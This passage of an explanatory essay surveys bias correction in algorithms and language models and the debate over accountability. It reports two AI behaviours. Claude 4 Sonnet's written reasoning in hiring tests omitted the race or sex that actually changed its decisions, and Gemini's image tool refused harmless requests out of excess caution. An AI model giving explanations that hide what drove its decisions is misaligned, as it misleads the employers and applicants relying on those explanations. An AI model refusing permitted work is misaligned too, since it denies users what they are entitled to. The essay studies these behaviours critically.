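| Equal rates of predicted success, applied to residency | International | 56% → 9% | 2% → 50% |
| | Domestic | 44% → 16% | 8% → 37% |

The first correction aimed at equal opportunity, so that successful men and women would be equally likely to get a correct prediction. It achieved this almost perfectly by predicting success for nearly everyone. Of every 100 women who would not finish, the system flagged 44 before the correction and 16 after it. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", meaning that the figures on an institution's dashboard converge while the errors affecting students stay the same or get worse. They do not mean that anyone intends to deceive. A college could adopt this correction in good faith, see the gap close and not know that its advisers were missing more students.

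The two middle corrections went wrong because, as the researchers implemented them, both treat the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students, and both methods widened this gap. The researchers call international students the advantaged group because they received more favourable predictions, but the label is awkward when a favourable prediction means no call from an adviser. Under the surrogate models, more than three quarters of struggling international students were not flagged.

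McConvey and colleagues then set both methods to favour whichever group had the lower rate of predicted success. The relabelling method now narrowed the gap from 16.1 points to 8.6, although it also missed more struggling domestic students. The surrogate method changed nothing, because it could not act on a majority. Even the new rule is only a guess about which group is disadvantaged, since a lower rate of predicted success doesn't show what causes it.

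The last correction in the table brought the groups' rates of predicted success close together, at 47% and 44%, but it would flag about half of all students. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact 100 people in the first weeks of term, and the list would be little help in deciding whom to see first. The two remaining methods changed few predictions. One changed 23 of the 42,138 when applied to age and none when applied to gender or residency.

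The study replayed old records, so it can show exactly which students each correction would have moved on or off the list, but not whether those students would have stayed at the college. The exact rates apply only to the replica, and the college counts students who transfer to another institution as failures. The mistaken assumption about small groups is more likely to occur elsewhere, because it comes from how the methods were set up rather than from this college's data.

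### What remains after every flagged decision is reversed

A more direct approach is to find the individual decisions that a bias changed and reverse them. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tried this in an experiment published in August. Barach trained a scoring model on US census records, using an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for an invitation to the next round of hiring. The model used education, working hours and type of employer, along with sex, race and whether a person was over 40. The audit then rescored each person with sex, race and age group set to the values of the advantaged group, and flagged any decision that changed.

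Before correction, women advanced at 0.078 times the rate of men. Reversing every flagged decision raised this ratio to 0.449 and the ratio for race from 0.386 to 0.582. Both are still well short of the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. The remaining gap comes from differences in education and working hours between the groups. An employer who wanted to close it would have to decide whether long hours in a past job are a qualification or mostly a sign that someone else was looking after the applicant's children.

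The published figures also show that the higher ratio comes almost as much from turning men away as from advancing more women. The model advanced 12.8% of people, and the audit flagged 8.0% of all decisions. Only 0.9% of decisions were rejections that the audit would overturn, so the other 7.1% must have been people who advanced and would now lose their place. The share who advance therefore falls to 6.6%. Combined with the two ratios for sex, this implies that the share of women who advance rises from about 1.4% to 3.6%, while the share of men falls from about 18% to 8%. An employer that reported only the ratio would hide the fall in the men's rate, and the men might reasonably ask about it.

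Barach recommends using the audit to guide human reviewers rather than to reverse decisions automatically. Reviewers who checked the 5% of decisions that the protected characteristics had shifted most would find 55% of the people wrongly rejected, compared with 6% if they simply picked members of disadvantaged groups. The experiment supports only the narrow conclusion that removing the direct influence of sex and race can leave a large gap. It used census incomes rather than hiring decisions, and Barach built the audited model, so the effects may differ considerably in size in a commercial product.

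### Biases that ordinary tests miss

Developers correct language models mainly by training them on human ratings. According to *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a study of clinical decisions, this training effectively suppresses explicit hate speech and overt stereotypes. But a model can still be influenced by a stereotype it no longer states.

Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues devised a test for implicit bias in language models, first described in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) and published in a journal the following year. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair groups with good or bad qualities. A language model has no comparable reaction time, so the researchers gave it two names, such as John and Sara, and a list of words such as "professional", "baby" and "kitchen",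 and asked it to put a name next to each word. They also asked models to make decisions about pairs of people. *Could you be wrong* (2025) recounts that most of the models they tested could pass the usual tests of explicit bias but still gave racist or sexist associations. When ChatGPT was asked afterwards, for the 2025 paper, whether it could be wrong, its reply immediately identified the bias in the associations.

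It isn't obvious how much the word test matters. Most users never ask a chatbot to assign "kitchen" to John or Sara, and a model that has learned from human writing will inevitably contain information about stereotypes. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research showing that much simpler models, built only from data on which words occur near each other, reproduce the associations that psychologists find in people. The decision tests are more worrying because the association affects what happens to someone. But both kinds of test use artificial questions, and they can show that a bias survives training but not how often it affects ordinary answers.

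Newer tests have more mixed results. The paper on inference-time reasoning found that reasoning before answering reduces a model's implicit bias in some cases but not in others. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) found biased associations in some models but not others under controlled conditions. It concludes that neutral-seeming answers should not be treated as proof that there is no bias. A developer whose model passes a test for explicit bias has evidence only of how the model performs on that test, and should say so when describing the correction.

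### Anti-bias instructions and an internal correction

Many companies that use a language model cannot retrain it, but they can instruct it not to discriminate. Earlier studies had found that such instructions worked well when a model screened job applicants. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether they still worked under more realistic conditions. They gave models CVs that were identical except for names suggesting that the applicant was Black or white, or male or female, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions.

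When the request was simple, the instructions reduced the bias to almost nothing. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared, both in commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and in models that anyone can download. In Mistral Small, one of the downloadable models, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. The gaps always favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that phrases on Meta's careers page such as "people from all backgrounds" might be responsible, but the gap was about as large when they removed those phrases.

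Small changes to the instructions had unpredictable effects on bias. Asking three commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed a racial gap of 6 to 9 points, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

Reading the models' reasoning did not help either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the applicant's apparent race or sex changed. The reasoning never mentioned race or sex. A rejected applicant who asked this employer for reasons could therefore receive a sensible explanation that left out what had changed the decision. The employer might pass on that explanation in good faith, which matters for answerability.

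The correction that worked better was applied inside the model. A language model turns each piece of text it processes into long lists of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks looked for the part of these numbers that reflects race or sex and neutralised it.

1. Run the model on texts about two groups, such as men and women, and average the activations for each group.
2. Take the difference between the averages, adjusted for how much each number normally varies, and scale it to length 1. This gives a direction, u, along which the groups differ.
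3. Find the midpoint, b, between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. When the model reads a new CV, replace each activation v with v − (v·u − b)u, where v·u is the position of v along u.

Suppose the average position is 3 for men and 1 for women, so that b is 2. Activations at 2.8 and 1.1 both move to 2. They no longer differ along that direction, and everything else about them stays the same. The researchers did this for race and for sex at every layer of the model.

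The remaining gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The method used directions learned from invented scenarios that stated or implied people's race and sex, yet it also worked on real CVs. It reduced bias even when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group, such as that of Morehouse College, which has mostly Black students. Deleting names from a CV would not have removed that clue. Most models scored only slightly lower on a broad test of knowledge after the correction. Two lost less than half a percentage point and another lost 1.1, though the smallest lost 3.7.

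This is strong evidence that the internal correction can outperform instructions, because the researchers compared both on the same CVs. But the correction requires access to a model's activations, so they applied it only to four downloadable models, and an employer that rents a commercial model can't use it. They also compared only Black with white and male with female candidates, using CVs from information technology and no detailed job descriptions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond differently to the same instructions.

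### A new error in place of the old one

Image generators once tended to produce white men when asked for a picture of a doctor or a chief executive. Google tuned the image generator in its Gemini chatbot to show a wider range of people. In February 2024, users discovered that it did this even when they asked for the American founding fathers or German soldiers from 1943, producing images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

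Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, explained in a blog post that the tuning had failed to account for requests where a range of people was clearly inappropriate, and that the model had become far more cautious than Google intended, refusing harmless requests. "A doctor" could be almost anyone, so a system that always draws a white man leaves most doctors out, but "a German soldier in 1943" refers to a particular army at a particular time. Google applied the correction meant for the first kind of request to the second kind as well, where it made the pictures false.

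Google restored the ability to generate images of people that August with a new version of the model, at first only for some paying users. The public evidence of the failure was mostly screenshots, along with Google's admission. This evidence shows that the errors happened and roughly why, but not how common they were. It also doesn't show how well the tuning had worked on the doctors and chief executives, since people had little reason to post those pictures.

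## The arguments over whether correction settles accountability

Even when a correction works as intended, people disagree about what the system's makers are still responsible for. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) divided reformers into "bias-fixers", who thought more mathematics could rid AI systems of prejudice, and "bias-blockers", who wanted to keep AI out of some decisions. Other people object to the corrections themselves, and still others think that an organisation could abuse its power even with a perfectly unbiased system.

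### Software is easier to fix than people

The best-known case for correction comes from a researcher who studied the health-care algorithm. Mullainathan (2019), in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, compares that study with one he published 15 years earlier. He and Marianne Bertrand had answered real job advertisements with invented CVs, half of them under distinctively Black names. They spent months faxing CVs and setting up voicemail for the applicants. A white name brought 50% more calls, but this was an average, so it didn't show that any particular firm had discriminated. There was no obvious remedy either, since training people out of implicit bias seems to have a modest effect at best. With the health algorithm, the researchers only had to analyse what it did with each patient. They then built a repaired prototype and offered health systems free help to build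 their own, and many accepted.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, apply the argument to the law. A court that suspects discrimination needs to know what rule an employer used to choose people, and why. Managers may lie about this or may not know. An employer that uses an algorithm has had to specify the outcome it wanted to predict, the data and the inputs. An investigator can examine those choices and change one fact about an applicant to see whether the score changes. The investigator can then work out how much of a gap between groups comes from each choice, and how much from disadvantages that existed before anyone applied. Bias should therefore be easier to prove and remove in an algorithm than in a manager. The benefits could be large. In a simulation of bail decisions in New York, an algorithm could have jailed 42% fewer people without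 any increase in crime, and Black and Hispanic defendants would have gained most.

The weakness of this argument is that it depends on somebody being allowed to examine the algorithm. The writer Cathy O'Neil told Axios that citizens have "no power to even examine or scrutinize these algorithms". Kleinberg and colleagues anticipate this problem and want the law to require that every component of an algorithm, including its training data, be stored and made available for examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Mullainathan also proposes a well-funded regulator with trained auditors, and points out that financial firms already keep similar records without giving up their commercial secrets.

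This is a good reply, but it changes the conclusion, because software's advantage over a biased manager now depends on records and on a regulator to whom the builders must explain their choices. Correction mostly settles accountability only where many of the means of holding people accountable already exist.

Mullainathan says that people construct explanations of their behaviour after the fact, but Karvonen and Marks found that a language model's written reasoning could be just as unreliable, since it never mentioned the race or sex that had changed its decision. However, they found this by giving the model the same CV under different names, which is much quicker than faxing CVs to employers for months.

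### Correction as an added bias

Pedro Domingos argued in a 2020 opinion article that corrections introduce bias. He compared algorithms to the formula y = ax + b and said that a formula containing nothing about race, sex or class cannot be prejudiced. To "debias" it, somebody has to change its outputs until they match a preferred proportion, such as equal numbers of men and women getting a credit card. On this view, debiasing adds a preference where there was none, so whoever makes the change should have to defend it.

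The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in a blog post, *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms*, that Domingos was half right. The formula may be neutral, but if x is biased, ax + b will be biased too. Suppose a lender calculates scores as y = 2x + 10, where x is a staff rating of each applicant. If staff rate one group 5 points too low, that group's scores will be 10 points too low, even though the formula treats every x alike. The lender could add the 5 points back before calculating the scores, but usually nobody knows how large such a bias is.

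A commenter on Gelman's post described a system that computer scientists at the University of Texas had used to evaluate PhD applicants. It sorted applicants' previous universities into "elite", "good" and "other", based on a survey of the department's own staff. The department could do the arithmetic correctly and still penalise good students from universities its staff looked down on.

Gelman accepts that a number can be biased against a group in one setting and in its favour in another, and that a correction adds another input that may itself be wrong. Amsterdam's Smart Check shows that this danger is real, because its bias changed direction after the city reweighted its data.

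Someone who sympathises with Domingos could grant that no system is neutral but argue that, because everyone wants accurate predictions, anyone who sacrifices accuracy should have to justify it. This argument doesn't count against corrections that improve accuracy. Suppose teachers write weaker letters of recommendation for Black students than for equally able white students. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a university's algorithm could learn that Black students do better than their letters suggest, but only if it has data on race. Using race would make its predictions more accurate as well as less biased. But in the earlier example, where the university's racism lowers Black students' graduation rate, only a moral reason can justify raising the predictions for those students above their recorded rate.

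Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, recalls his colleague Solon Barocas warning that many fairness efforts might be affirmative action in disguise, and would meet resistance once people noticed. Narayanan agrees that no neutral formula determines how strong a correction should be, and thinks the public has to debate it, which concedes something to Domingos. But people who decide to leave the record's injustice in the predictions should have to defend that decision too.

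### Whether anyone should build the system

Powles and Nissenbaum, in *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), think that discussion of bias distracts people from a more important question: "Should we be building these systems at all?" Companies present the spread of AI as inevitable. Admitting to some bias can help them do so, because it makes the problem look like a manageable side effect of progress, and every reduction in bias then counts as a victory. A successful correction can even do harm, because making facial recognition work equally well on women of colour also makes those women easier to watch.

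In 2020, software for sharpening blurry photographs turned one of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man, and Yann LeCun of Facebook commented that such systems are biased when their data are biased. In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, a sociologist's account of the dispute, Zajko (2020) observes that people can use this explanation to deflect responsibility, because it places the source of the problem outside AI.

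In *Beyond Debiasing*, a report for the campaign network European Digital Rights, Balayn and Gürses argue that when lawmakers rely on companies to debias their own systems, the companies gain the power to decide what counts as discrimination and how much correction is enough. They would restrict debiasing to the narrow uses that suit it. They also want affected people to be able to trigger independent audits and demand redress.

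Evidence about hiring software supports some of these worries. Narayanan suspects that many employers don't know how to identify good workers and that they buy software that hides this. He calls a bias audit of such software "a bandage for a bandage". Sellers advertise these audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent auditors test whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested one video-interview tool, it scored the same video much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. An employer could use such a tool to select men and women at equal rates while learning almost nothing about the applicants.

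Attention to bias may not crowd out the larger question, though. Axios traced the backlash against AI in 2019 to Joy Buolamwini's research on bias in facial recognition. Campaigners won bans on the technology that year in San Francisco, Oakland and two towns in Massachusetts. In Amsterdam, welfare recipients who objected to scoring everyone could not stop Smart Check, which ended because of disappointing results, including on bias. Narayanan sympathises with the critics, but says their claim that small improvements forestall deeper reform is hard to test.

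Refusing to build a system can also harm people. Lechterman argues that people whom self-driving cars would save have a powerful objection to delaying the cars. An applicant whom a prejudiced manager turns away could likewise object to a ban on hiring software, if the software would have judged her better. Whether the product works therefore matters to both sides, and a bias audit doesn't establish that.

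### The mulching proposal

Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) use satire in *A Mulching Proposal* to show why it might not be enough for a system to work and treat every group alike. They pretend to advise a company that turns elderly people into food. Its software finds people with few social ties, estimates from photographs whether they are over 60, and sends drones to collect them. The researchers test it for bias and find that it selects 44.6% of white men who are not transgender, but under 1% of some other groups. After the engineers add data on 3,000 more people, the rates for all 30 groups lie between 41% and 57%, and no group's rate has fallen.

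The company then improves its accountability, which the paper defines as people's ability to address the system's failures. The drone lists the variables that counted against each person and gives them ten seconds to object. Anyone who objects speaks to an operator, who can reverse the decision. Relatives have 30 days to appeal afterwards.

The company now meets common demands for fairness, accountability and transparency, but it is still murdering people. Keyes and colleagues remark that how it makes the sausage can matter less than the fact that it is "making people into sausage". Meeting those demands therefore cannot be enough to make a system acceptable.

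One might reply that the company isn't really accountable, since its own employee hears the objections. But even if an independent court heard them, with plenty of time and the power to punish the company for its mistakes, the court might be allowed to ask only whether a person was really old and friendless. It would then save people who were middle-aged or popular and send everyone else back to the drones.

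A fairer objection is that nobody needs an audit to reject murder, so the example proves little about hiring or lending, which have acceptable aims. The satire still refutes the general claim that fair treatment and a right of appeal are enough. But to condemn any real system, a critic needs a separate argument about that system's purpose.

Consulting the public would not necessarily solve the problem either. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026) updates the joke for language models that developers adapt to the values of different communities. Each community has a preferred rate of mulching for each group, and the model does well if it comes close to those rates. The company discards complaints and replaces them with computer-generated survey responses. In a serious footnote, Hong and colleagues say they don't think all such work is evil, but they add that treating values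 as a technical problem may not be enough to prevent harm.

### Deciding by prediction

Narayanan applies a similar test to COMPAS, the tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity, courts would still be using the scores to jail people for what they might do, which some legal philosophers consider unjust because it fails to respect people as responsible agents. Narayanan also cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay in jail does grave harm. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detaining them.

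In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), including Narayanan, extend the criticism to any organisation that uses machine learning to predict people's futures and makes decisions about them on that basis. They argue that such systems share flaws that are hard to fix technically and that cancel out the promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency. They conclude that people should regard each system as illegitimate, meaning that nobody has the right to decide in this way, until its developer shows how it avoids these flaws. Narayanan gives an example of how a good prediction can fail to support a good decision. Two students may be equally likely to drop out, one because she is struggling and the other because she plans to run an investor-funded start-up. A counsellor would help the first much more than the second.

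Kleinberg and colleagues have a strong answer to this. People who decide without software also make predictions, usually worse ones, and it is hard to see how anyone could hire without predicting. But Wang and colleagues do not demand a ban, since a developer can overcome their presumption against such software. Some decisions also need less prediction than they seem to. Juan Carlos Perdomo has shown that, under certain conditions, an agency does more good by spending less on identifying the neediest people and more on helping a larger number.

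The two sides are partly answering different questions. If an algorithm lets a city jail 42% fewer people without more crime, that is an excellent reason to prefer it to unaided judges, but someone who thinks the state should not jail anybody on a prediction can still object. In their 2024 journal version, which draws on a review of 387 reports, articles and web pages, Wang and colleagues make the different claim that predictive optimisation fails "on its own terms". Evidence about how well the systems work could settle that claim, but not whether courts may detain people for crimes they haven't committed.

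### The same rejection everywhere

A selection rule that is harmless when one employer uses it may be harmful when all employers do. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) begins with the claim that an arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. Suppose the few graduates of Williams College in a lender's data all happened to default, so its software now rejects everyone who went there. The decision is arbitrary in Creel and Hellman's sense because it doesn't serve the lender's own aims. But a rejected applicant who complains about this is in effect saying that the lender owes it to her to pursue its own profits more efficiently, which would be an odd obligation. They allow that an arbitrary decision can be wrong for other reasons, for example if the lender broke a promise, and they treat criminal justice differently.

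The problem arises when many employers use the same software. Over a third of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies, have used the hiring software HireVue. Suppose that ten employers each wrongly reject one in ten qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same person is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they all use the same software and it receives the same information each time, the chance is one in ten, even though each employer's error rate is unchanged and the average qualified applicant still gets one wrongful rejection.

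When many employers use the same hiring software, it can shut the same people out of all those jobs. This can happen even after developers have corrected the software for bias, because the excluded people may be spread evenly across races and sexes. A more accurate system would exclude fewer people, but if every employer used it, they would all still reject those people. Creel and Hellman think that shutting people out of so many opportunities needs a justification, and that arbitrary software cannot provide one. Even software that serves the employers' aims may not be justification enough.

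They propose adding randomness. They imagine 1,000 applicants, of whom ten are well qualified. One model finds all ten except Juan, and another finds all ten except Alice. If ten employers all use the first model, none of them will shortlist Juan. If the software instead picks one of the two models at random for each decision, the chance that all ten employers reject him falls to 1 in 1,024, although each employer still misses one good candidate.

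This depends on the models making different mistakes, and the paper itself gives reasons to doubt that they will. Image classifiers that competing teams train on the same photographs tend to make the same errors, such as confidently identifying a squirrel on a wet stone as a sea lion. Randomness does not help a person whom every available model rejects. She would need someone to judge her another way, such as by interviewing her.

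### Explaining power to the public

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises the philosopher Seth Lazar's view that public agencies and private companies increasingly use computers to govern people, by setting and enforcing the rules that institutions run on, as when a platform polices what its users post. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Lazar argues that governing power is legitimate only if it meets a requirement of publicity, which means the community must be able to know that those who exercise it have proper authority. Those who govern by computer therefore owe the community an explanation showing that the system reaches the right decisions for the right reasons and that its training data are suitable evidence. A correction may make the decisions right, but it doesn't show the public why they are right or who had the authority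 to make them.

This duty is owed first to the political community, so it doesn't require an explanation of every decision, though Lazar leaves room for individual explanations as well. Public reports alone may seem to neglect the people with most at stake. Choudhury, for example, would not learn from one on facial recognition why officers thought he was the burglar. A right to an individual explanation can rest on other grounds, such as the need to challenge a mistake.

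It's less clear whether private companies have the same duty. Creel and Hellman doubt that an employer owes applicants a rule they can understand. They see explanations as a way to help expose discrimination, let people correct false data and show applicants what they could improve. If an employer with five staff isn't governing anyone, Lazar's argument gives no reason to require more of it. But a supplier whose software screens applicants for dozens of the largest companies may affect more careers than most public officials do. How much it has to explain depends on whether that influence counts as governing.

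### What accountability cannot decide

Lechterman argues that accountability is mainly a way to check whether people have met a standard, and cannot show that the standard is a good one. The court in the mulching example has this problem. A welfare agency could give a full account of its system and prove that false positive rates are equal, but it would still need a separate argument that equal rates are the right goal, or that it should be scoring claimants at all.

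One objection is that standards often develop through hearing accounts. Courts worked out much of the law of negligence by listening to people explain how accidents had happened and deciding whether they had taken enough care. Lechterman can accept much of this, and he adds that demanding accountability where no standard exists can be a way of asking for one. But a court that announces a new standard is also making law, and its right to do that must come from something other than hearing accounts. Until standards are settled, disagreement about them can help those who want to avoid accountability. A 2019 study counted 84 separate initiatives to set out ethical principles for AI, and Lechterman warns that when standards compete, organisations can choose the ones that burden them least.

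Some of the disputes in this section would disappear if people said which kind of accountability they meant. Suppose the maker of the health-care algorithm installs the repaired version in every hospital and keeps complete records. Kleinberg and colleagues could correctly call the algorithm accountable because a court could find out whether it had discriminated, while Powles and Nissenbaum could correctly call it unaccountable because patients had no say in whether hospitals should use such software.

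Domingos and Gelman would still disagree about whether an uncorrected system is neutral, and Gelman has the better argument, since somebody chose the system's inputs. Mullainathan compares algorithms with the biased people they might replace. The week after his article appeared, the researcher Abeba Birhane asked of such tools, in a talk at a leading AI conference reported by Axios, "is it even necessary in the first place?" A system could be less biased than the people it replaces and still be unnecessary, so someone who agreed with both of them about the facts would still have to decide whether to compare the system with those people or with having no system at all.

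### What is owed for past harm

Correcting a biased system helps the people it assesses afterward but does nothing for those it has already harmed. Mullainathan describes the repaired health-care algorithm and the health systems that wanted help, but his article does not discuss the patients the old version had passed over.

| Remedy | What it provides | For a patient whom the algorithm passed over |
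|---|---|---|
| Repair | A system that no longer makes the error | A fairer score next year |
| Explanation | An account of what happened and why | The news that her score predicted her costs, and who chose that |
| Apology | An admission that someone wronged her | A statement from the hospital or manufacturer that takes responsibility |
| Compensation | Something to make up for the loss | Money, or priority for a place now |

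An organisation can provide any of these without the others. A company may pay damages on condition that it admits nothing, or apologise without changing what it does. The Dutch government suffered a consequence when it resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, but the resignation didn't give parents their money back or an explanation of why officials had accused them.

If the builders meant no harm, used methods that experts considered reasonable and fixed the flaw as soon as they learned of it, they have a good defence against blame. They may also have one against demands for an apology, at least if apologising means admitting a wrong. But there is still reason for an explanation, because the patient can reasonably ask what happened to her even if nobody was at fault.

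Compensation is harder to decide. Lechterman notes that the first users of a new technology bear the consequences of its flaws, while a diagnostic system may become far more accurate as it receives data from more patients. He adds that public health has long dealt with this kind of unfairness. Many countries, for example, pay people whom a vaccine has injured without requiring them to prove that anyone was negligent. The same reasoning would support a fund for people harmed by early versions of AI systems, since later users benefit from what developers learned from those harms. A company also has a reason not to look for bias if finding it exposes the company to thousands of claims. A fund would weaken that reason if all companies paid into it whether or not they found anything.

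Someone would still have to identify the people to compensate. Creel and Hellman observe that an algorithm that could pick out the people it had misclassified would not have misclassified them. Hindsight sometimes helps, as when Obermeyer and colleagues could see from later records how ill the patients had turned out to be. A lender has no such evidence about rejected applicants, because nobody can observe whether they would have repaid loans they never received. It could run old applications through the corrected model and contact everyone whose result changes, but the corrected model will also make mistakes.

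Even perfect records might not show who lost a place. Suppose the health-care algorithm wrongly passed over 200 equally ill patients, and a fair system would have had room for 50 of them. No patient can prove she would have been one of the 50, but each lost a one-in-four chance. If a place was worth $8,000, the hospital could pay each patient $2,000, which would cost the same as compensating 50 people in full. Such payments work only for losses that money can roughly replace. Keyes and colleagues mock the idea that money can replace any loss by having their fictional company offer bereaved relatives another elderly person "of equal or greater wholesomeness" at a discount.

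Repair can also make the other remedies harder to provide. If an organisation overwrites the old model, nobody can run it again to find out whose results were wrong or why. Kleinberg and colleagues want companies to store every component so that courts can detect discrimination, and the same records would help people who seek an explanation or compensation.

Juan's case is harder. If Creel and Hellman are right that a single arbitrary rejection wrongs nobody, then none of the ten employers wronged him by its own decision, although together they shut him out of work. Each could say it owes him nothing. To get compensation, he would have to show that someone was responsible for all ten using the same software, perhaps the company that sold it.

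## Who answers when many parties build and use a system

Juan could at least find out which company sold all ten employers their software. Many applicants could not, because hiring software often combines parts from several companies, and the employer using it may have built none of them. Each company can correct its own part and still be unable to explain why the whole system rejected someone.

### One rejection and five parties

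*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) uses a hypothetical case to show how this happens. An employer licenses a CV-screening platform from a software vendor. The platform contains a matching model made by a specialist developer. Eighteen months into the contract, the vendor buys the developer and installs a version of the model that differs from the one in the fairness documents. The employer sets its cut-off scores as the vendor recommends and relies on the vendor's summary of how fair each component is. Eventually a recruiter notices that the system filters out certain groups unusually often. Nobody can tell whether the problem existed before the takeover, resulted from it, or comes from how the new model interacts with the employer's cut-offs. The vendor blames the cut-offs, the employer blames the model,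 and the developer's staff say that responsibility passed to the vendor with the sale.

Suppose the vendor now corrects the model, and an applicant whom the old version rejected asks what happened to her.

| Party | What it controls | What it can see | What it can truthfully account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training data, target variable and design | Its own tests, but rarely how a particular employer uses the model | Why it built the model as it did |
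| Software vendor | How the parts fit together, updates and recommended settings | The model and its scores, but often not applicants' race or who got the job | What it changed, and which version scored her, if it kept a record |
| Employer | The choice of software, the cut-off and the final decision | Its own applicants and hires, but not the inside of the model | Why it bought the software and set that cut-off, and whether its results have changed since the correction |
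| Recruiter | Decisions about the people the software passes on | The CVs and scores on her screen | Whether she looked at this application, and what she decided |
| Applicant | What she submits and whether to complain | The advertisement and the rejection | Only her own application |

Even if everyone answered honestly, the applicant might not learn why the system rejected her. The employer knows that she fell below the cut-off but not what lowered her score. The vendor could work that out only if it had kept the old version of the model. Like the Ontario college, the employer can change how it uses the scores but not how the model produces them.

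Some people have no rejection to ask about because they were never shown the opportunity. In 2016 journalists reported that advertisers on Facebook could exclude users by "ethnic affinity". Facebook defended the categories, then removed them from advertisements for jobs, housing and credit three months later. In 2018, as Katyal recounts, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a complaint alleging that another Facebook tool let employers show advertisements for roofing and driving jobs only to men. People who could bring such a complaint were hard to identify because, as the ACLU's lawyer explained, "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing."

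### When no single part is biased

Sharma and Molamohammadi searched three research databases for work on hiring software, bias and accountability, and compared what they found with laws in the European Union, New York City and Colorado. They had no data from a working system and could not examine contracts, which vendors keep secret. Their paper therefore explains how supply chains can obscure a bias, but not how often they do.

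Bias may arise only when the parts of a system work together, so testing each part separately can miss it. Suppose a vendor's system scores 100 job applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 30 people score 80, 40 score 60 and 30 score 40. In group B, 10 score 80, 80 score 60 and 10 score 40. Both groups average 60, so the vendor can truthfully report no difference in average scores. But an employer that interviews everyone above 70 will interview 30 people from group A and only 10 from group B. Another employer, with a cut-off of 50, will interview more people from group B, 90 compared with 70 from group A.

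If the first employer complains, the vendor could change the model so that 20 of the people in group B who scored 60 now score 80. This closes the first employer's gap but leaves the second employer's unchanged. It also makes the vendor's own test show a bias, because group B's average rises to 64.

Vendors and employers may also address bias by different measures. One company's CV reader might ignore race and sex, while another's ranking software aims for equal selection rates and the employer checks the four-fifths rule. Each can claim to have dealt with bias by its own measure, yet the combined system may not satisfy any of these measures.

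Sharma and Molamohammadi call this difficulty in testing "evaluation convolution". They call the difficulty of finding which part caused a bias "attribution convolution", and the difficulty of repairing it when the party with the legal duty to act lacks the technical means "remediation convolution". The employer cannot rewrite the model, and the vendor cannot change the employer's cut-off. The result is "accountability convolution", in which no party has both the knowledge and the control to make the whole system fair.

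They add that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system even if everyone cooperated, which seems too strong. An employer can test its entire system with pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, as Karvonen and Marks did with language models, without knowing how any part works. That would reveal a bias in the result, though not its source. With the vendor's help, the employer could then look for the source by changing one part at a time. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, also think people can overcome the technical challenge of tracing harms through pre-trained components. If they are right, the main obstacles are secrecy, missing records and the lack of any duty to cooperate.

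### Four barriers to accountability

In a 1996 study, Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to holding people accountable for the harm computers cause: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. The 2022 paper, which she co-wrote, updates them for machine learning. Bias correction affects each barrier differently.

"Many hands" means that so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to say whose action caused a harm. In 1996 Nissenbaum was describing companies where nobody makes all the decisions, and programs that depend on other programs and on hardware. Developers now also build on pre-trained models, which are themselves the work of many people. Some CV-screening systems, for example, use versions of the language model BERT. Its makers designed it for general use, and a bias may appear only when someone adapts it to a narrow task. Correcting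 bias usually doesn't remove the difficulty of tracing responsibility and can add to it, because someone has to choose a fairness measure, someone else may reweight the data, and a consultant may test the result.

Programmers have long described bugs as an unavoidable hazard of software that nobody has to answer for. This view is a barrier to accountability, and bias correction does the most to lower it. Cooper and colleagues point out that computer scientists developed methods to reduce discrimination when they could have treated it as one more bug or settled on a tolerable amount of it. People then came to expect developers to address discrimination, and a developer who ignores an available remedy looks negligent.

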